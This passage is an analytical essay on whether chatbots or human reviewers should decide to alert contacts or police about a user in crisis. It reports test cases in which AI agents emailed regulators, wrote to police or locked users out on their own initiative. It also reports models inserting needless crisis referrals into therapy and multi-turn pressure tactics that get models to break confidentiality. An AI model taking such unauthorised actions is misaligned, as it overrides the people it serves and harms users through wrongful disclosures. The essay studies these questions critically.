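Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that had already made other models leak, so the percentages can be used to rank the agents but not to predict how often they would leak in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of these five at the task and the worst at discretion, while Claude Opus 4.7 did well at both. Three simple interventions also cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and improved task performance, which suggests that much of the problem is fixable. Fu, Qin and colleagues tested workplace agents separately in *CI-Work* and found violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent.

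However, a model that scores well may do worse after further training. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), harmless-looking training to make a model more helpful can lead it to bring up private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that let a model make disclosure decisions would therefore need to repeat the tests after each round of training.

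### A real need and the wrong recipient

In the girl's case, somebody really does need to know, but the contact may be the wrong person to tell. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated similar situations in conversations between two models. One played a person holding private information and the other played someone asking for it. In some conversations nothing required the information, while in others a real process required it and the person asking was either the rightful recipient or somebody else. For example, a billing office needed a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asked for them.

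All four models tested always shared the information with the rightful recipient, but all four also gave it to the wrong one in some conversations where the need was real. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly shared it more often when a process required the details than when the asker merely held a relevant job elsewhere. A suicidal crisis creates a far stronger need than a refund does. If the same weakness carries over to crises, a model would be most likely to text the wrong person when the danger is most obvious.

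That condition is quite uncertain, because the models were playing people who guarded their own data while an adversary tried to persuade them to share it, and none of the four was a leading model by late 2026. Ebead and colleagues also found that making the character sceptical reduced improper sharing but sometimes led the model to refuse people who were entitled to ask.

A broader objection, cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026), is that much of this testing treats contextual integrity as a checklist instead of finding out what norms real communities hold. The paper's interviews with 12 disabled adults show how much a checklist can miss. Participants judged the same disclosure by opposite norms, depending on whether they thought of the recipient as a patient, non-judging assistant or as the company storing the data. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5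 labelled what was proper, and the researchers kept only the cases on which several simulated attitudes to privacy agreed, which leaves out contested cases like the girl's.

The tests also leave out the central conflict, because the model never has to decide whether to protect a user by breaking their confidence against their wishes. The users in these tests want a message sent or a form completed, and the model has to avoid saying too much.

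### Confidentiality dilemmas

Tests based on professional ethics come closer to measuring whether a model can judge when to disclose. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, reviewed ten guides and standards for therapists and found that they require therapists both to keep a client's data private and to send the client to hospital when necessary. The guides give no formula for resolving conflicts between these requirements, so a model trained on them would still have to decide which one prevails in a given case.

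In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,058 Chinese-language scenarios, including 150 on confidentiality, privacy and records. A simulated user then pressed the model for up to 15 turns with tactics such as pleading urgency, expressing distrust and offering to keep a secret, while a search procedure looked for tactics that would get the model to break an ethical rule. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in its first reply in 7.5 per cent of scenarios, and at some point in the conversation in 31 per cent. For the older GPT-4.1, the figures were 13 and 52 per cent. Two models specialised for mental health had broken a rule in 78 and 94 per cent of scenarios by the end.

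These rates cover all eight areas of ethics together, and an automated judge assigned them, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.5 would break a confidence. But they show that a model's first answer to a dilemma poorly predicts its last. This matters if the chatbot can send messages, because whoever holds the phone can keep pressuring the chatbot. The girl might beg it not to tell, and the partner might pose as her to find out what it has already disclosed.

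Professional duties also differ from place to place. In *PsychEthicsBench*, Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested 14 small open models on principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists, and scored confidentiality as one category. The models often cited American bodies even though the prompt specified Australia. A model that made the same mistake about a duty to report could notify an agency with no jurisdiction, or assume it must report when it is only allowed to. Shen and colleagues also found that a model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of whether it behaved ethically, so developers can't give a model good judgment just by making it refuse more often.

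Some tests address disclosure duties more directly. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) includes dilemmas about confidentiality and about a minor's autonomy, and scores both the choice and the reasoning. For *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), four licensed therapists wrote statements about suicide, violence, abuse and neglect that would oblige an American therapist to stop and assess whether to report or intervene. The researchers scored six models' replies. Even though the statements were deliberately unmistakable, a therapist's immediate duty would be to assess, usually by asking more questions, and a model that reported straight away would skip that step.

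Scoring these tests requires a right answer, and clinicians often disagree about what it is. In *Reasonable suspicion in reporting child maltreatment*, a German survey of 2,487 health professionals, 22.7 per cent of paediatricians and paediatric surgeons saw no more than a low to medium suspicion of abuse in the written cases, compared with 35.7 per cent of psychotherapists. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared German paediatricians with American ones, who are legally required to report, and concluded that doctors' own inconsistency influenced their reporting more than the law did. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they weighed safety, engagement and cultural context differently.

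Therapists disagree about hard cases, so it would be unfair to reject models for failing to match a consensus. But therapists can still avoid plain mistakes. Peart and colleagues also report that, in experiments by Moore and colleagues, models replied inappropriately to at least 20 per cent of short cases on average, compared with 7 per cent for sixteen human therapists. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiments tested replies rather than decisions to disclose. The most relevant comparison would give current models and clinicians the same confidentiality dilemmas and record whom each would tell, but no one seems to have done this.

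### Crisis referrals in the middle of trauma therapy

A model can also mistake treatment for an emergency. In prolonged exposure, an established therapy for post-traumatic stress, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress so that they learn they can bear it. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions of this therapy and had three other models judge the replies.

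The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model had inserted crisis lines or emergency services into the exercise. In another 49, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mistook a patient's memory for a present event. When a patient recalled being held hostage, it told the patient to obey the authorities on the scene and move somewhere safe if possible. In the study, the result was bad advice, but a model able to call the police might have sent them to a hostage crisis that had ended long ago.

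Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for soothing people and pointing them to help. That is plausible, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only two of the 274 cases, compared with 139 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so making a model safe doesn't have to make it over-react. The judges also agreed only weakly about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate, and only six of the 250 moments involved imminent risk. The study is better evidence that some models misread distress than that caution in general does harm.

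### Models that contact the authorities unprompted

Some models have gone further and reported people without being asked to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked in a simulated drug company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly on its values. It found evidence of faked clinical trial data and emailed regulators. Anthropic wrote that in such set-ups the model would frequently lock users out of systems or write to the police and the press. Earlier models had done so too, but less readily. The company thought such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong when the model had incomplete or misleading information.

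Later tests showed how much this behaviour depends on the set-up. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged various kinds of misconduct and found that reporting rates differed widely between model families. Prompting the agent to act morally raised the rates considerably, while giving it more tools and a clear workflow, and so more obvious alternatives to reporting, lowered them. By the same logic, a chatbot whose only tool is texting the mother will probably text her more often than one that can also bring in a counsellor.

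Anthropic's results from Petri, an automated testing tool it released in October 2025, are more troubling. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless in the test scenario, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. They seem to have reacted to the resemblance to a scandal without checking whether anyone was being hurt. In its system cards for later Claude models, into early 2026, Anthropic said unauthorised reporting was rare but still happened.

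These tests show that a developer can change a model's readiness to report by changing a sentence in its instructions, so that sentence is part of the disclosure decision. They don't show that a support chatbot would call the police about a teenager, because all of them involved corporate wrongdoing in invented companies, and several used prompts that encouraged bold action.

### What developers tell their models

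Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should think and behave. It says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once other options have run out, but for now it tells Claude to "basically rule out" doing so. The reasons it gives are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that "our society hasn't adapted to or set up support for unauthorized AI whistleblowing". The constitution acknowledges that Claude may therefore fall short of what an exemplary professional would do. Claude may still object, decline to help, or use a reporting channel that an authorized person has opened to it, and it should always point users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

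OpenAI reached a similar position in a different way. Its 2025 Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, said that a model may pursue only the goals its instructions give it and must not take up others, such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". It gave whistleblowing as one of the examples. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and care and harm minimisation among the others. OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The girl made her intent clear when she asked the chatbot not to tell anyone, so a model that put faithfulness first would presumably keep her confidence unless the service had instructed it otherwise.

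Both companies' documents address a model acting on its own initiative. Neither prohibits a service from building an alert, telling users about it and having software send it. Anthropic's passage also concerns misconduct, so it applies more clearly to a report about the partner than to a message that the girl is not safe alone tonight. But Anthropic's reasons can still be tested against authorised automation.

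Better judgment would remove the first reason by definition and weaken the second, since a model that erred less would do less damage, but it would not address the third. A child protection worker who takes a call from a therapist can ask how the girl sounded, whether she has said such things before and whom she trusts, and can call back the next day. If the report comes from a model, the worker has no such caller to question. The agency may not know whether the message is genuine, and it could receive so many reports that it misses the urgent ones. Even a model with perfect judgment would face these problems until somebody set up a way to verify its reports and answer questions about them. The third reason loses most of its weight when the model alerts an adult whom the user chose in advance, because the procedure for that already exists.

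The constitution warns elsewhere that because all copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and "consistent mistakes compound". Suppose that 10,000 users are in the girl's position, with a contact who lives with the abuser, and that any decision-maker has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking that danger. If 10,000 therapists each handle one case independently, about 500 will alert the abuser's household, and the number will almost certainly be between 400 and 600. If one model handles every case and its copies are perfectly correlated, the average is still 500, but there is a 95 per cent chance of no such mistakes and a 5 per cent chance of 10,000.

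Correlation therefore makes mistakes happen together without increasing their average number. That can be an advantage, because a company that discovers the blind spot can correct it everywhere at once, while retraining 10,000 therapists would take much longer. But the company has to discover it first, and if the partner reads an alert and beats the girl, she is unlikely to file a complaint. Real models are also less uniform than the example assumes. GPT-5 leaked different facts when Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated the same prompt, and this variation spreads the mistakes out but makes them harder to find by testing. Better judgment would reduce the 5 per cent, but to catch the remaining mistakes, a service would have to find out what happened in the homes that received its alerts.

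## Whether human reviewers decide better

A language model's poor judgment about whom to tell justifies having a person decide only if people judge better. The case for human review assumes that a reviewer will catch most of the model's mistakes and add few of her own. A reviewer who approves a false alarm adds only delay, but one who dismisses a correct warning leaves the person in danger worse off than if there had been no review.

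Companies publish almost nothing about how their reviewers decide ordinary cases. Two decisions became public, one because the user later killed eight people and the other because the police made an arrest. Both concern referrals rather than alerts to a family, so they are not closely comparable to the case of the 15-year-old girl.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence. Staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. She then killed six more people at a school there, five of them students, and killed herself.

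O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company made no referral in June 2025 because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold required. The reviewers do not seem to have been careless, since about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

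OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, reasoning that violence may be imminent even if a user never mentions a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. Like OpenAI, software that correctly applied the June 2025 rule would not have referred it. Software that referred every account flagged for violence would have reported this user to the police, along with everyone else it flagged. OpenAI has not said how many people that would be.

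After eight deaths, it is easy to say that one would now refer the case to police. O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that the criteria had changed "several months" earlier. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for an exact date. If the change came before the shooting, reviewers could have applied the new criteria to cases they had already closed, and might have reached this one in time. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

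The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia's lawsuit, covered later in September by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, also alleges that the review team wanted a referral and the leadership refused. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the reviewers judged correctly but lacked the authority to act, which supports giving reviewers more power rather than replacing them with software. If OpenAI's version is true, either the threshold for referral was wrong, or there was no fault because the messages did not reveal enough.

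Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published the conversations and OpenAI refused to give them to the province. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral more than seven months before the attack, either. The province's filing claims only that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". The ban achieved little, because the user opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed it, and the company discovered it only after the police had released her name.

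### The arrest in Florida

According to the arrest report, a woman in Florida told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the statements, that they went to a human review team because they were severe, and that the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, for a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, and an arraignment set for 2 November. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary".

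This decision looked easier than the one at OpenAI because the messages named a target and a means, and lacked only a date. A simple program could have reached the same answer, so the case is weak evidence of what the reviewers added. They may have added a sense of whether she meant it. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) reports that a reviewer judged the threat credible, but the public doesn't know what the rest of the conversation contained, or whether the team considered contacting anyone except the police. Nearly everything known comes from the sheriff's office, and Anthropic had not commented publicly when the arrest was reported.

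There was no shooting, but that would be true whether the arrest prevented one or she never intended one. A wrong decision to stay silent can end in deaths, lawsuits and a published apology, while a wrong referral ends in an arrest that looks like a success. Managers who learn mainly from the mistakes they hear about will therefore keep lowering the threshold for referral, whether or not it was too high. OpenAI's revision may well have been right, but the fact that it lowered the threshold is not evidence of that.

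### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child protection agencies offer better evidence about reviewers, because they keep records of thousands of decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of possible maltreatment and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a computer program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from administrative records. Its first version estimated how likely it was that the child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. Like these screeners, a chatbot company's reviewers must judge quickly, on partial information, whether a computer's warning justifies intruding on a family, although they are deciding whether to send a report rather than responding to one.

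For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017 to calculate the correct scores and compare them with what the screeners did.

The screeners often recognised when a score was too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and to around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators went on to open a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, so the screeners were not merely being cautious.

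Staff did less well with scores that were too high. If the estimated risk of foster care was in the top band, the system labelled the family for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all families with this label and 57 per cent of those who had it by mistake. So they noticed some difference, but they still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, since the corrected score is also an estimate and most of the errors were small.

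De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons the screeners could resist wrong scores. The screeners had the details of the call and could open the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The score came without an explanation, and an explanation might have led them to accept it too soon. The researchers could not test these factors by varying them, and they asked whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Reviewers at a chatbot company may likewise never have done the job without flags.

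This evidence is almost a decade old, and later research on the same tool is mixed. A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which defends the county's own tool, reports a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners did not know what data went into the score. Some felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners also made a collaborative game of working out how the tool behaved, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The county now also uses the score to set a default. Unless a supervisor intervenes, the highest-scoring families with a child under 16 are investigated, and lower-scoring families whose children are all at least seven are not. Supervisors regularly intervene, but there can be more than 80 decisions in a day, and the default stands whenever they do not act.

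Research on race gives a clearer reason to keep people involved. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the screeners did. In its review, the county prefers a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that introducing the tool cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk families. The two studies make different comparisons, so both could be right. Screeners with the tool may have been fairer than either the tool alone or screeners without it.

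Evidence that the tool improved decisions overall is weaker. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found no sign that it made screeners more consistent. A later evaluation by Stanford researchers, which the county summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), found more investigations of high-risk families, fewer of low-risk ones, and fewer removals of children within six months. But the county also changed other policies in the same period.

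### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided that problem with an experiment in *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026). In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers chose at random, for each of 4,681 children, whether the team could see a score similar to Allegheny's.

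Children whose teams could see it had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Harm, measured by an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest effect that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The number of investigations did not rise, so the teams must have made better choices about which families to investigate. The share of investigated families in which workers found an injured child rose by about five percentage points, from 6 per cent.

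Oddly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Their notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. With the tool, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The teams seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

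State law prevented the trial from testing whether the software would have done better alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, children would have done slightly worse than under teams with the tool, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that people can decide better with the software than without it. It is plausible that they also decide better than the software alone, but the evidence for this comes only from modelling.

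Reviewers at a chatbot company also lack an advantage that the Colorado workers had. The Colorado tool was designed to use past records, leaving the workers to consider what the caller had alleged. At a chatbot company, the software and the reviewer read the same conversation, so the reviewer can correct the software only by reading it better. Current models read much better than the Colorado tool, a 2010s scoring formula that did not process the text of the allegation.

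### Deferring to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag and to act on false flags despite evidence against them. De-Arteaga and colleagues review older studies, many of them of pilots, in which complex tasks and time pressure increased automation bias and accountability for one's decisions reduced it. They also describe algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore software after seeing it err. Research has found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting. A reviewer of the girl's messages has to do both, because they must judge whether she is sincere and predict whether she will act tonight.

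Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan with AI training diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

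A little deference does a lot of damage when most flags are false. The earlier worked example had a reviewer who passed 90 per cent of true flags and 10 per cent of false ones, which raised the share of correct alarms from 12 to 55 per cent. Suppose that she approves a share *a* of all flags without really reading them and judges the rest as before. She then passes

a + 0.9(1 − a) of the true flags and a + 0.1(1 − a) of the false ones

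If the reviewer approves one flag in ten without reading it, the share of correct alarms falls from 55 to 39 per cent. If she approves half of them without reading them, it falls to 19 per cent, not much better than the software alone.

Because seven in eight flags are wrong, though, a bored reviewer has more reason to dismiss a flag than to approve it. If she dismisses half of the flags unread, the number of people in danger who get help falls from 1,215 to about 608. The share of alerts that are correct stays at 55 per cent, because she discards true and false flags in equal proportion, so a company that checks only the alerts it sends would not notice the drop.

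*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, is the broadest evidence on combining people with software. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the software, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the software was better. Many of the experiments used short tasks with a known answer and little at stake, and they predate current models. Even so, the results suggest that if accuracy is the only reason to have a human reviewer, that reason will no longer hold once software judges these cases better than the reviewer does.

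In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. He argues that human oversight can also do harm, because the promise of it makes officials comfortable with software they would otherwise reject. He proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that the oversight works before relying on it.

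Green wrote about governments, but OpenAI and Meta do something similar when they tolerate many false flags because a reviewer reads them before an alert goes out. A sensitive detector followed by a careful reviewer may be the best arrangement available, as the worked example suggests. But it depends on the reviewers' accuracy, and the companies' announcements give no figures on that.

### How far clinicians agree about suicide risk

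Hiring clinicians as reviewers would help less than one might hope. In an experiment published by Regehr and colleagues in 2015, Canadian social workers interviewed the same suicidal patients, played by actors, and differed considerably over whether the patients needed to be in hospital. Differences between patients therefore can't explain the disagreement, which came from the social workers.

Their forecasts are also poor. Woodford and colleagues (2019) pooled eight studies in which clinicians had classified patients by risk without a formal scale. The clinicians had given a high-risk rating to only 31 per cent of the patients who went on to harm themselves, and 22 per cent of the patients with that rating harmed themselves. The patients had mostly come to hospital after self-harm or for psychiatric care, so self-harm was far more common among them than among chatbot users. The clinicians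 had also met their patients, while a reviewer has only a transcript.

Disagreement can at least be put to use, because it sets a minimum on how often reviewers err. If two reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Suppose that they disagree about a share D of conversations. Their average error rate is then at least

D / 2

so reviewers who disagree about 30 per cent of cases must be wrong in at least 15 per cent of their decisions. The true rate may be much higher, since both can make the same mistake. A company can measure D next week, without waiting to learn what happened to anybody.

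These findings don't by themselves favour software. A model trained on clinicians' labels learns from the same disagreements, and if experienced psychiatrists can't make a forecast reliably, the evidence may not be enough to make one. But clinicians' skill lies less in forecasting than in finding out what patients need and arranging it, and most review systems give them no chance to do either.

### When review adds something

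The Allegheny screeners and the Colorado teams had several advantages that reviewers at chatbot companies may lack.

| Condition | Colorado teams | Reviewers at chatbot companies |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | About a quarter of discussions took 15 minutes or more | OpenAI aims to complete Trusted Contact reviews within an hour, but gives no reading time |
| Authority | Free to ignore the score | Can dismiss flags; lawsuits allege that OpenAI's managers overruled a recommendation to refer |
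| Information the software lacks | The current allegation | Little, if both read the same conversation |
| Training | Social workers, led by a supervisor | OpenAI describes specially trained staff, with mental health experts for difficult cases |
| Feedback | Researchers linked decisions to later hospital records | None published |

Reviewers need time to read the conversation because checking a flag takes longer than accepting it. A one-hour target for the whole process does not guarantee that time, since a team on a busy night can meet the target by spending two minutes on a conversation that needs ten.

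A reviewer must be able to refuse an alert without giving more justification than she would for approving it, and to make a referral without colleagues who protect the company's reputation vetoing it. She also needs options besides telling the girl's mother or telling nobody, because a choice between only those two makes poor use of her judgment.

Information is the condition that chatbot companies most clearly fail to meet, and it may be the easiest to improve. A reviewer who joined the conversation, as Holly Wilcox proposed, or asked a crisis team in the girl's county what help is available at midnight would learn things the software could not find in the transcript. A reviewer without such powers has an advantage only if they read the transcript better than a model does, and that advantage will shrink as models improve.

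The Allegheny experience suggests that reviewers should learn to judge conversations before they learn to judge flags. A company could have new staff assess some conversations without flags, and let all reviewers record their own view before they see the software's assessment. It could also include harmless conversations with false flags, and dangerous ones with known outcomes, to identify reviewers who have stopped reading the conversations.

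Feedback is the hardest to provide. A screener in Colorado works in a system that eventually records some injuries and removals, but a reviewer who dismisses a flag will probably never learn whether the user was all right. Li and colleagues recommend recording the software's input and output, its uncertainty, the human review and what followed. With such records, a company could reopen old decisions when its criteria change, as OpenAI could have done after revising its own. A company could also ask users and the people who received alerts whether the alerts helped.

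Learning about the flags that reviewers dismissed, however, requires somebody to reread those conversations and perhaps contact users the company had decided to leave alone. Measuring disagreement requires a second reader for every conversation in the sample. Each check would improve review but would also expose what the girl wrote to at least one more stranger.

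## Privacy, trust and the willingness to confide

Every reviewer, however good, is another person who learns the secret. The 15-year-old girl asked the chatbot not to tell anyone that she had thought of ending her life and that her mother's partner hits her. Even if a reviewer reads her messages and decides to tell nobody, a stranger at a technology company now knows both things.

### Whether software alone is more private

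If software reads a conversation instead of staff, fewer people know about it, and no employee can recognise a neighbour's daughter or repeat her story to a friend. Some companies already use software to keep staff away from private text. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions Anthropic's Clio, which uses AI assistants to find patterns across many users' conversations, so that staff observe users only indirectly. An alert differs from Clio's output because it has to identify one person.

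Some people also find it easier to confide in a machine. In a study described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, nearly 60 per cent of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them to a telephone interviewer less than 24 hours later. Some of these denials may have been truthful, since such thoughts can pass within hours. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. One felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it was not a person and would not judge her.

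However, people also distinguish between human listeners. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent*, 10.4 per cent of patients disclosed suicidal intent to research assistants, but only 5.6 per cent to clinicians. Clinicians can usually do more in response, such as arranging a hospital admission. The gap suggests that patients worry about what will happen next as well as who is listening. If so, removing the reviewer but keeping the alert would not address the more serious worry, which is what will happen next.

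Removing the reviewer would also mean that more people heard about false alarms. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the software flagged 11,335, of which 9,985 were harmless. If a stranger reviews all the flagged conversations, about 2,200 alerts go out. Without review, no stranger reads them, but all 11,335 lead to alerts, and nearly 9,000 more users who were in no danger have a parent or friend told that they might be. An alert usually reveals less than a transcript, but most people would probably still rather have a stranger read their old poem than have their mother told that it was a warning sign.

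The risk also accumulates for regular users. In the same example, a harmless conversation had a 1 per cent chance of causing an alert without review and a 0.1 per cent chance with it. If each conversation carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one false alert over 100 harmless conversations is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% without review, and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% with it

A user who faced the higher risk would have good reason to watch what she wrote.

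A company can make review less intrusive. Reviewers don't need the girl's name to judge her messages, so the software could remove it and restore it only if they approve an alert. A second program could also dismiss the plainly harmless flags before anyone read them, though reviewers would miss any real crises it dismissed.

### Teenagers and confidential health care

Critics of alerts argue that people confide less when they expect disclosure. If so, this counts against alerts that people approve as well as alerts that software sends on its own. The best evidence comes from adolescent medicine, where researchers have studied the question for decades.

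The randomised trial *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) involved 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention it. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5 per cent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drug use and mental health, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Students who heard a promise were also more willing to seek care in future, at 67 per cent compared with 53 per cent.

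A chatbot that sends alerts can honestly promise confidentiality only with exceptions. In the trial, 62 per cent of students who heard that kind of promise said they would return to the doctor, compared with 72 per cent of those promised complete confidentiality. The exceptions therefore made students less willing to return. These students were still somewhat more willing than those whose doctor said nothing about confidentiality, though that difference could be due to chance. The students were responding to an imaginary appointment, and probably few of them were in crisis.

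Girls who were already using a confidential service reacted more strongly. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002) reports a survey of 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, 59 per cent said they would stop using all its sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Eleven per cent said they would give up or delay tests or treatment for these infections, even though the survey stated that parents would hear only about contraceptives. By analogy, a service that alerts parents only about suicide might also hear less about violence at home.

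A later national survey, *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services* (Jones, Purcell and colleagues, 2005), suggests that the effect depends heavily on what parents already know. According to MDedge, a medical news site, about 60 per cent of the 1,526 girls said that their parents knew they were using a clinic. Most said that under a notification law they would keep using the clinic or turn to over-the-counter methods such as condoms. Teenagers who have already told their parents lose little from an alert, but they also gain less from it. Those with something to hide are the most likely to stop confiding, and some, like the girl, have good reason to hide it.

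All of these figures describe what teenagers said they would do. *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services* (Leichliter, Copen and Dittus, 2017) used a national survey and came closer to measuring behaviour. Among sexually experienced 15- to 17-year-olds, 22.6 per cent said they would avoid sexual health care because their parents might find out. Only 17.1 per cent of the young women with this worry had been tested for chlamydia in the past year, compared with 38.7 per cent of those without it. Testing did not differ significantly among young men. The survey can't show that the worry caused the gap, but *Be legally wise*, an article on HIV prevention, cites studies in which more adolescents sought HIV tests once they could consent without a parent.

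### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

Many people already hide suicidal thoughts from professionals. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a study of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had been in therapy, 39 per cent had never told their clinician about the thoughts. For *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), researchers asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought could follow even from mild suicidal thoughts. Shame mattered too, but less.

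*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* draws on interviews with patients who had denied suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason patients didn't report such thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018).

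Chatbot users have similar fears. In the survey *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 21.3 per cent of the 202 participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. Not wanting to burden or worry another person was an even more common reason, given by 62.4 per cent. Alerting a relative causes the burden or worry these users were trying to avoid, even if the alert is accurate and the relative is kind.

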